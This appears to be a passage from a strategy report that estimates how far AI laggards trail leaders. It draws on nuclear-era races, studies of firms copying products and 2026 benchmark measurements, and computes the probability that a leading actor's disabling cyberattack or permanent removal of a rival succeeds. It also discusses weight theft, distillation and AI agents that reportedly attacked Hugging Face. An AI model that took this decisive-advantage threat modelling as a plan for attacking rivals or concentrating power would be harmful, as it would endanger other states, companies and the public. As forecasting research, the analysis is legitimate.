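*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) lists the years in which five states first had a fission bomb, a hydrogen bomb and an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Ord based the list on a longer one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The United States was the first to get all three, and the Soviet Union was second. The same two states also raced to launch a satellite, to put a person in orbit and to build missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. The dates for these three races come from the general historical record. So do all the months below, because Ord's list gives only years.

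| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| ICBM | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | about 12 months |
| Person in orbit | USSR, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months |
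| Multiple-warhead missile | US, 1970 | USSR, about 1975 | about 60 months |

The median lag is 11 months if the device the Soviet Union tested in 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb. But Ord points out that this device got most of its power from fission, and that the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. With the later date, the median is about two years. The ICBM is also hard to date. The Soviet Union flew one in August 1957, before the United States did, so it came second only if we date the missiles from when they entered service.

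These six cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. The same two states competed in all of them, and both based their early space rockets on military missiles.

Other states were much further behind. Ord's list contains twelve lags, for four followers in each of three technologies, and the median lag is 10.5 years. The last of the five states to get each weapon was between 16 and 26 years behind the first. Some of these states did not invent what they acquired. Britain, for example, had ICBMs nine years after the United States because it bought American Polaris missiles.

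### What spies contributed to the Soviet bomb

The 49-month lag for the fission bomb would probably have been longer without espionage. According to Ord, spying is commonly estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which implies a lag of five to six years without it.

Part of the saving came from correcting a mistake. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow neutrons, and Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of it and uranium. In 1940, they concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which is extremely expensive to make. In March 1943, spies reported that the Americans and the British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The physicists then considered other layouts and almost immediately found one that worked, with lumps of uranium arranged in a lattice.

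In the same month, the Soviets learned that such reactors would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that the Soviet Union saved two years in total, mainly because it would otherwise have learned about plutonium only in August 1945.

Besides spying, the Soviet program benefited from uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany. According to the head of the program, this brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The bombing of Hiroshima also proved that the weapon worked, and the Soviet government expanded its program immediately. We can't simply add up the time saved by each kind of help, because a better reactor design is of little use to a program still waiting for uranium.

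Based on the speed of the leaks, Ord expects key AI ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Rival teams would then be "only just behind".

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, but the Soviets took almost four more years to test one. Most of the remaining work was industrial, because the stolen design did not give them the plants to make the plutonium. In the American program, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent of the spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. AI may be different, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

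### Small gaps in ideas, large gaps in results

Followers were often only slightly behind in ideas. After the news of fission became public in January 1939, three physicists or teams independently realized that a chain reaction was possible, all within about a week of one another. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb. German scientists reached the same conclusion in July and British scientists in early 1941, while the Soviet Union learned it from spies in 1943.

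Germany was only two months behind on one of the most important ideas in the race for the atomic bomb, but it never built one. One reason was that German scientists underestimated how well graphite slows neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure, and never discovered the error. They had to rely on heavy water instead, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists had published correct results on graphite in an American journal in 1940, but apparently nobody in Germany noticed.

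The leader made mistakes like this too. For two years, American scientists didn't realise that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. Ord also writes that the head of the American uranium committee filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

These episodes suggest that the lag between two capable rivals is usually moderate but occasionally very long. One wrong number can delay a whole program for years, and the people who rely on it have little reason to check it again. A prior for the lag should therefore give some probability to values several times the median.

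### Late starts and slow work

A laggard can be behind because it started later or because it works more slowly. Let S be how much later it starts, I how long it takes and N how long the leader takes. Then

LT = S + I − N.

For the fission bomb, suppose we count from the moment each government made a major commitment. Ord dates this to September 1942 for the United States, which tested a bomb 34 months later. He does not give an equivalent date for the Soviet Union, but August 1945, when it expanded its program after Hiroshima, is a reasonable choice. It started 35 months later than the United States and took 48 months, so

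LT = 35 + 48 − 34 = 49 months.

On this accounting, about 70 percent of the lag came from the late start. If both states had fully committed in the same month and then taken as long as they did, the lag would have been 14 months. The calculation is rough because the Soviet Union already had a small program before 1945 and benefited from what it had learned about the American one. But it suggests that 49 months is too long an estimate of the lag in a race where both sides are already spending heavily.

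### How quickly companies copy one another

Studies of companies have larger samples. The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators needed on average about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its costs. These figures come from actual imitations for 34 of the products and from the innovators' estimates for the other 14.

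Individual products varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. Where copying was as expensive as inventing, the usual reason was that the innovator had know-how from long experience that did not appear in its patents and that rivals couldn't easily find out.

To convert the ratio of .70 into a lag, we also need to know when the imitator started. In 1985, Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learn what a company is doing. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Once the product or process existed, they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

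Suppose an innovator needs 60 months (an invented figure) to develop a product. A rival that waits for the product, spends 12 months finding out how it works and then needs 70 percent of the innovator's time to develop its own version will be 12 + 42 = 54 months behind. Another rival hears of the innovator's decision 15 months into the project and starts at once. It has no finished product to copy, so it may need the full 60 months, but it would then finish only 15 months behind the innovator and more than three years ahead of the rival that waited.

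In practice, companies seem to fall between these cases. Of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample, 60 percent were imitated within four years. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found a similar lag for roughly the same period. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, competitors began to enter after 3.4 years on average, down from almost 33 years for earlier products. Agarwal and Gort attribute the drop mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms.

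Patents explain less of the remaining delay than one might expect. Firms estimated for Mansfield that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by at least four years for about 15 percent. Those longer delays are a poor guide to a race in which the laggard fears for its survival, because it would presumably ignore a patent.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track when firms build on one another's work. It finds that the most common lag averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Rumours about a rival's plans spread faster, so a company can know within a year what its rival has done and take several more years to make use of it.

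### Pioneers that lost their lead

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used old magazines and books to identify the first company in each of 50 product categories, such as cameras, dishwashers and personal computers. In the 36 categories with full data, 47 percent of the pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led the market.

The companies that led when sales first took off did much better. Only 8 percent of them had failed, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years.

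These gaps are too long to use as lags, because many other companies had often entered the market before the early leader did. 3M introduced its copying machine in 1950, and Xerox followed in 1959. A magazine report from the time said that about 30 companies were already making copiers by then, so the lag between 3M and its first competitor must have been much shorter than nine years.

A pioneer's failure in business also doesn't show that a laggard would survive in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. A follower in a market can take as long as it likes to catch up, but in the model a rival could disable the laggard within weeks. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 kinds of frequently bought consumer goods and finds that a longer lead gives the pioneer a larger advantage in market share. Second entrants eliminated that advantage, but only after more than two decades.

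### Which past cases fit an AI race?

The possible reference classes give very different lags, partly because they measure different things.

| Reference class | What the lag measures | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Six superpower races | first state to second | median 11 months, or about 2 years |
| Products of 1967–86 (Agarwal and Gort) | first sale to first competitors | mean 3.4 years |
| Early market leaders (Golder and Tellis) | pioneer's entry to early leader's entry | mean 13 years |
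| All followers in Ord's list | first state to each of four others | median 10.5 years |
| Last followers in Ord's list | first state to fifth | median 19 years |
| Products of about 1900 (Agarwal and Gort) | first sale to first competitors | mean almost 33 years |

The laggard in the model is the second actor to reach the capability, so the best reference class consists of actors that came second in earlier races. These should be actors that knew what they were trying to build, wanted it badly and had resources similar to the leader's. The superpower races fit this description best, though there are few of them.

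The average adopter's delay is a poor guide to how far the leader's closest rival is behind. Mansfield reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in American coal, steel, railroads and brewing to start using an important new technique. But a brewery that went without a new machine for ten years may simply have decided that it wouldn't pay, so we can't infer much from the delay about how soon it could have had the machine if its survival had depended on it. Long adoption lags are more relevant to estimating when an ordinary country will have very capable AI.

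The data on competing products fit AI races better because they cover the first rivals to arrive and because the actors are companies, as in much of AI development. But companies stay out of markets that look unprofitable, so 3.4 years probably overestimates the lag of a rival already trying to build the same thing.

For two fully committed rivals, a lag of about one year seems a reasonable middle value, with a plausible range from four months to five years. This judgement is based mainly on the six superpower races. One year is about 19 times as long as a typical disabling attack but less than half as long as a typical removal attack, so these races support the lag-favouring condition much more strongly for disabling a rival than for removing one.

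The estimate also assumes that AI projects proceed at the speed of rocket and bomb programs. If AI does much of the research and both rivals finish each step ten times as fast, S, I and N shrink by a factor of ten, and so does the lag. A one-year lag would become about five weeks. If the attack still took 19 days, the condition would still hold, but by a much smaller margin. The lags between today's AI developers are better evidence on this than those of the 1950s.

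### The races that people remember

People tend to call something a race only if a rival was close, so lists of famous races probably contain too many short lags. Suppose that half of all important technologies had a lag of one year and half had a lag of ten years. If historians describe 80 percent of the close cases as races but only 20 percent of the others, then 80 percent of the races in their books have the short lag. A modeller who relied on those books would set the probability of a short lag at 80 percent instead of 50 percent.

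*Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues against fear of losing an AI race if AI is only as important as electricity or cars. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", it points out, but this didn't even give the United States much of an advantage, and all developed countries have electricity today. A lead often comes without any means of attack, and in those cases the length of the lag hardly matters to a modeller.

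Other gaps in the record hide long lags. According to Ord, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb. Germany and Japan never finished, so a list of completion dates omits them. This doesn't affect the lag between the first and second states as long as another state comes second. But if Germany had been America's only rival, the list would give no figure for the fission bomb lag, even though America's lead would have been very long.

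Lags also look too short when the real pioneer has been forgotten. Many people think Miller Lite was the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found that another brewer, Trommer's, had sold one 14 years earlier, so counting from Miller Lite leaves out those 14 years. They suspect that managers often make this mistake in surveys, because successful firms come to see themselves as the pioneers. In one widely used database, 52 percent of businesses said they were among the pioneers in their market.

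All these biases make recorded lags too short, which is a reason to put more probability on lags of several years than the six superpower races alone would suggest. However, those races had only two serious contestants, and the lag between first and second is likely to be shorter when there are more capable projects.

### Four years without an attack

From the summer of 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only state with atomic bombs. It had used two of them against Japan, and its relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. Its lead was also longer than the leader's in most of the other races, but it never attacked the Soviet Union.

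One explanation is that an attack that permanently disempowered the Soviet Union would have taken longer than 49 months. According to Ord, the United States was producing enough uranium for one bomb every two months at the end of the war. At that rate, it would have made about 24 more by August 1949, in addition to its plutonium bombs. The Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people within five months. Even if each of the 24 bombs had killed as many, the total would have been about 3.4 million, and the Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed more than 20 million of its people. In the model's terms, AT may well have been greater than LT, in which case the lag-favouring condition would have been false despite the long lead.

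The other explanation is that American leaders did not want such a war. Some people close to the project hoped to share the technology. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr persuaded President Roosevelt that the Soviet Union should be told about the bomb before anyone used it, although Churchill rejected the idea. If this explanation is right, the case is evidence against the assumption that a leader with enough time will attack, but not against the lag-favouring condition, which concerns only what the leader is able to do.

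Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. One case is also weak evidence about leaders in general. If half of all leaders in this position attacked, we would still have a 50 percent chance of seeing no attack in a single case.

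## How long are the lags between AI developers now, and will they last?

Earlier technology races suggested a lag of about one year between two committed rivals. Several organisations now measure the lag between AI developers directly, and most of their figures fall between four and eight months. These organisations compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. By 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. The leading American companies are closer to one another, often within weeks.

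### What the newest measurements find

The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the world's best model was last not significantly better.

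This test is lenient because an open model passes if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of the random resamples that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. Another estimate comes from the average gap, which was 8 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of almost seven months.

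One lag can have several values because the frontier moves only when somebody releases a better model. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is higher than the score of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, but lower than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. By these scores, Kimi K2.6 was somewhere between five and eight months behind. The scores are also uncertain by several points.

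Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

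1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI chooses the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same ability as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked only two months behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattacks. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because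 it has few such simulations. It also warns that the narrower gap does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Epoch's newer results are at the long end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. The lag was about seven months on a September test of spatial reasoning that used photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

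| Measurement | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | open and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
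| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open and closed models, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

### One model, several lags

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), so Moonshot no longer lagged behind either company on this test.

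A week later, the British and American institutes reported a very different result in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 turned none. On the 32-step corporate network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the leading models 28.5.

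Kimi K3's 17 steps fall between the averages for Opus 4.6 (16), which was about five months older, and Mythos Preview (22), which was about three months older. On this test, Kimi K3 was therefore probably three to five months behind, though the institutes do not estimate the lag in months themselves. It may have been further behind in writing complete exploits. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's success with websites is hardly evidence against his estimate.

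A modeller has to decide which capability matters before choosing a lag. The cyber tests are the closest match for an attack that disables a rival's computers, but no benchmark measures the ability to remove a rival permanently.

### The lag between rival companies

If the actors in the race are companies, the laggard is the second company to reach a given level, wherever it is based. Epoch's scores give a rough estimate of how long after the first company it got there.

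| ECI level | First company | Second company | First Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, 2 months later | Alibaba, 3 months later |
| 150 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google, 3 months later | Alibaba and Moonshot, 8 months later |
| 155 | OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | same day | none after almost 4 months |

These dates are sensitive to small errors. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, for example, missed 150 by about a tenth of a point in November 2025, and the company's next flagship passed that level more than two months later.

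The leading company also keeps changing. Google took the top score in November 2025, OpenAI overtook it in December, Google regained the lead in February 2026, and OpenAI was ahead again in March. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to Epoch. Today's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company would lead at the moment that matters, and a modeller needs only the gap between first and second place, whichever companies hold them.

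That gap depends on the number of serious competitors. Suppose that n projects are equally likely to succeed at any moment, and that each would take M months on average, with exponentially distributed times. When the first project succeeds, the other n − 1 are still running, and each still has an average of M months to go. The average wait for the next success is therefore

M / (n − 1).

If M is 12 months, two projects would finish 12 months apart on average, and five projects only three months apart. Real projects learn from one another, so their finishing times are not independent, but the calculation shows why lags can be much shorter among several strong companies in one country than between two countries.

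### Why the measured lag may be the wrong one

The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present ability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present ability. Nearly all the measurements are backward-looking, but the race model needs the forward-looking gap at a capability level nobody has reached yet. The two gaps are equal only if the lag stays constant.

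Public benchmarks also make laggards look better than they are. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's results.

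Saturated benchmarks, on which every good model scores near the maximum, also hide gaps. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. So a small gap in scores does not imply a short lag. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, which could take weeks or a year to close.

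Another source of error is that testers mostly compare released models. If a leader uses a model internally before releasing it, its real lead is longer:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − laggard's delay before release.

If the measured lag is six months, but the leader waits four months to release its model and the laggard waits one, the real lag is nine months. The leader's delay could grow as models become more dangerous, as the restricted access to Mythos Preview suggests. Epoch also lists unreleased models as a reason its figure may be too low.

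Today's laggards can study the leader's products soon after the leader finishes them. A leader that planned to attack would have no reason to release the system it meant to use, so the laggard might have nothing to copy and might not even know that the capability was possible. Current lags therefore probably underestimate the lags in a race where leaders keep their systems secret, unless laggards steal those systems.

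### How laggards catch up

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to catch up, because the thief gets the finished model. The lag shrinks to the time between the leader's success and the theft, plus the time the thief needs to get the model running. Copying the file is quick. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). If each takes up one byte, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them all in a little over six hours. The thief would still have to break in, stay unnoticed and own enough chips to use the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took private code within days, although a frontier developer presumably guards its best weights more carefully.

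A laggard can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has since accused Moonshot of it too, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Distillation doesn't need much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power.

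But the copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Ho adds that long chains of reasoning typically require a model to learn from its own trial and error, so the laggard still has to build that part of the training itself.

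Published results help other developers even when they omit the details, because they show that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less computing power. Ho notes, however, that even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

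Researchers move both to and from the leading developers, and they take knowledge with them. These moves may help leaders at least as much as laggards, because early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices.

### What keeps laggards behind

Ho thinks computing power determines who can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with less of it tests fewer ideas as well as training smaller models.

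A rough calculation suggests that copying and efficient use of chips already shorten laggards' delay by more than a year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of between two and 3.5 each year, which means it grows tenfold in 1.8 to 3.3 years. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can therefore afford what the leader could afford two or three years ago, but the measured lag is only about seven months. The calculation is loose because it compares the total budgets of a few companies with the cost of single models, but it suggests that lags of several years are possible if copying ever stops working.

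American export controls on advanced chips help maintain the gap in computing power. Chinese companies get around the controls partly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen, since American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale. After that, the gap depends on how well China can make its own chips. He quotes the chief executive of Zhipu AI, Tang Jie, as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

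Governments can also restrict the models themselves. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US government told Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Such a restriction cuts off the outputs that laggards might use for distillation. But it doesn't affect weights that a spy has already copied, and it gives foreign governments a reason to build or support their own developers.

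### When AI speeds up its owner's research

A leader can also use its best AI to do research on the next one. Many people expect this to lengthen its lead, but that depends on whether we measure the lead in time or in capability.

Suppose a leader's AI begins to make its research five times as fast, and the laggard is six months away from the same speedup. The capability that matters takes another 24 months of work at the old speed, so the leader reaches it in 4.8 months. The laggard gets the speedup after six months and then also needs 4.8 months, so it arrives at month 10.8, six months after the leader.

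The capability gap, however, grows very large in the meantime. When the leader arrives, the laggard is still 1.2 months short of the turning point and has more than 25 months of work left at its current speed, although it started only six months behind.

Similarly, in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead and a fast final phase, the follower still finishes exactly six months after the leader, so LT stays at six months. The extra capability can help the leader only by shortening its attack.

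The earlier calculation, in which research at ten times the speed cut a one-year lag to about five weeks, holds only if both rivals work at the higher speed for the whole race. A developer that is already behind when the leader's research accelerates has to make up the existing lag at the old speed, unless it gets help.

The lag does change if the two sides benefit unequally. These cases vary the example, with invented numbers throughout:

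| What happens | Leader arrives | Laggard arrives | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both eventually work 5 times as fast | month 4.8 | month 10.8 | 6 months |
| The laggard has fewer chips, and its AI makes it only 3 times as fast | month 4.8 | month 14 | 9.2 months |
| The laggard uses the leader's released AI to work twice as fast until it has its own | month 4.8 | month 7.8 | 3 months |
| The laggard steals the finished model a month after the leader completes it | month 4.8 | month 5.8 | 1 month |

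In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden jump in AI progress. Societies have been able to overpower rivals whose technology was some decades behind. If AI makes all technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead equals 30 years of progress at the old rate, even if the acceleration was gradual.

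One reply is that faster progress may also mean faster copying, which would shrink leads. The table's last two rows show how large this effect could be. Another is that a software lead does not immediately become a weapons lead. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the leader keeps its AI secret and can also use it to speed up manufacturing. In a race model, the argument supports a shorter attack time more than it supports a longer lag.

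### Is this happening yet?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. At the new pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of roughly 8 points, compared with about 4 at the old pace. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which people could have introduced without AI systems doing the research.

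The ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If AI progress were already strongly speeding up further AI progress, the index should be accelerating. The straight line is only moderate evidence against such strong feedback, because an ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research effort, and AI assistance could be making up for ideas that have become harder to find.

Leads have not clearly widened either. Epoch's estimate of the lag between open and closed models rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell. In April 2026, Ho described the gains from AI research assistants as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expected that to change within a few years and thought the change could widen the gap even if computing power stayed as unequally distributed as it was.

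An AI that thinks of ideas ten times as fast may not speed up research tenfold, because it still has to test them on the same scarce chips. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress until 2030 slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates dramatically, for instance because AI speeds up AI research.

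A modeller should therefore give self-reinforcing progress some probability, but should not assume it when setting the median lag. If it happens, a leader with much more computing power could run more AI researchers than the laggard, which would lengthen the lag.

### A distribution for the lag

For the leading developers of two rival states, a reasonable median lag is seven months, with an 80 percent range from two months to two years. These figures are a judgement. The range is almost symmetrical around the median on a logarithmic scale, and a bell curve on that scale gives about a 29 percent chance of a lag over one year.

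The median is close to the average lags that Epoch and CAISI found between Chinese and American models, and to the newest results on cyber tasks. Unreleased models and private benchmarks are reasons to raise it, while theft and the greater effort a state would make once it understood the danger are reasons to lower it. The corrections in each direction might be several months, and it is hard to say which is larger.

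Two months is a realistic lower end because the lag at one ECI level was only about three months in 2025, and a successful theft could shorten it. The upper end has to be well above the 14 months that Epoch has already observed. Without copying, the tenfold difference in spending would correspond to a lag of two or three years, and some laggards in earlier races were four or five years behind. Still, the direct measurements deserve more weight than the six superpower races, so this median is lower than the one-year lag those races suggested.

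For the lag between two leading companies in the same country, a median of two months and an 80 percent range of two weeks to eight months seem reasonable. Such companies have similar access to chips, hire from the same pool of researchers, and have recently reached the same scores within about three months of each other. The upper end of the range allows for the possibility that the leader stops releasing its best models, so competitors have to match them without seeing them.

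## What probabilities come out, and which input matters most?

We can now put evidence-based numbers into the formula for exponential durations. As before, a, d and l are the average attack, defense and lag times, p = d / (a + d), q = l / (a + l), and the leader's attack succeeds with probability P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The results below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Three worked cases

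Suppose an attack that disables a rival's computer systems takes 7 days on average, a defense against it takes 43, and the rival is 120 days behind. Then

p = 43 / (7 + 43) = .86

q = 120 / (7 + 120) = .945

P = 1 − (1 − .86)(1 − .945) = 1 − .14 × .055 = .99.

This is the chance that the attack lands in time, not the chance of a unipolar outcome, because the rival might still recover afterwards.

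In the second case, an attack removes the rival for good. The attack takes two years on average, a defense takes one, and the lag is still 120 days. In the third case, attack and defense are both ten times as fast as in the second, with the same lag.

| Case | Attack | Defense | Lag | p | q | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disabling a rival's systems | 7 days | 43 days | 120 days | .86 | .94 | .99 |
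| 2. Removing a rival for good | 730 days | 365 days | 120 days | .33 | .14 | .43 |
| 3. Removing a rival ten times as fast | 73 days | 36.5 days | 120 days | .33 | .62 | .75 |

The lag is four months in all three cases, but the outcome ranges from near-certain success to likely failure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In the formula, a four-month lag gives q = .5 only if the attack also takes four months on average. His view therefore requires a very capable AI to be able to remove a rival within months, as in the third case but not the second.

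### Which inputs come from data?

Only the 43 days and the 120 days are measured, and neither is exactly the quantity in the model. Verizon's 43 days is the median time human-run organisations take to patch a flaw completely. If patching times are exponentially distributed, a median of 43 days corresponds to a mean of 62, which raises p to .90 and leaves the result at .99. The 120 days is the average lag between open and closed models in early 2026 on Epoch AI's more lenient test.

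The 7-day attack is an assumption, though not far from the roughly four days OpenAI's agents took to get from their first internet access to administrative control in the attack on Hugging Face. The two years for removing a rival is the short end of Pimpale's estimate for building a usable first-strike capability. The one-year defense is based only on a guess that defending takes half as long as attacking, and the tenfold speedup in the third case is hypothetical.

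The earlier ranges give better inputs. Their medians are 19 days for a disabling attack, 2.2 years for a removal attack, seven months for the lag between two rival states and two months for the lag between two companies in the same country. The formula needs only ratios, so medians can replace means if used throughout. For well-resourced defenders, p was somewhat above one half, and 0.6 is a reasonable value. There was no estimate of p for removal attacks, so the table keeps the one third from the second case.

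| | Disabling attack (p = .6) | Removal attack (p = .33) |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival states, 7 months apart | q = .92, leader succeeds .97 | q = .21, leader succeeds .47 |
| Two companies, 2 months apart | q = .76, leader succeeds .90 | q = .07, leader succeeds .38 |

With p at one third, the leader has a better than even chance if the attack takes less than three times as long as the lag, or less than 21 months for two rival states. The middle estimate for a removal attack is only slightly longer, so if it is modestly too high, the leader could be the favourite.

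The .47 is probably too high if the laggard has nuclear weapons. Such a state doesn't need advanced AI to respond to the leader's preparations. A leader would also want to be almost certain of success before it attacked. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez points out that nobody can test a first strike on the real target, and reports the guests' view that near-certainty would remain extremely hard to reach even with AI. Waiting for more confidence lengthens the leader's attack time.

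### When is it worth refining a prior?

Multiplying out the formula gives

P = p + q − pq.

If p rises by some amount, P rises by that amount times (1 − q). If q rises, P rises by the increase times (1 − p). Each prior therefore matters less as the other approaches one.

For a disabling attack between two rival states, the range for p was wide, from .40 to .75, because the evidence on well-resourced defenders is thin. But q is .92, so moving p across that range raises the result only from .95 to .98. Years of better research on the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity would therefore hardly change this estimate. For a removal attack, q is .21, and the same change in p would raise the result by .28.

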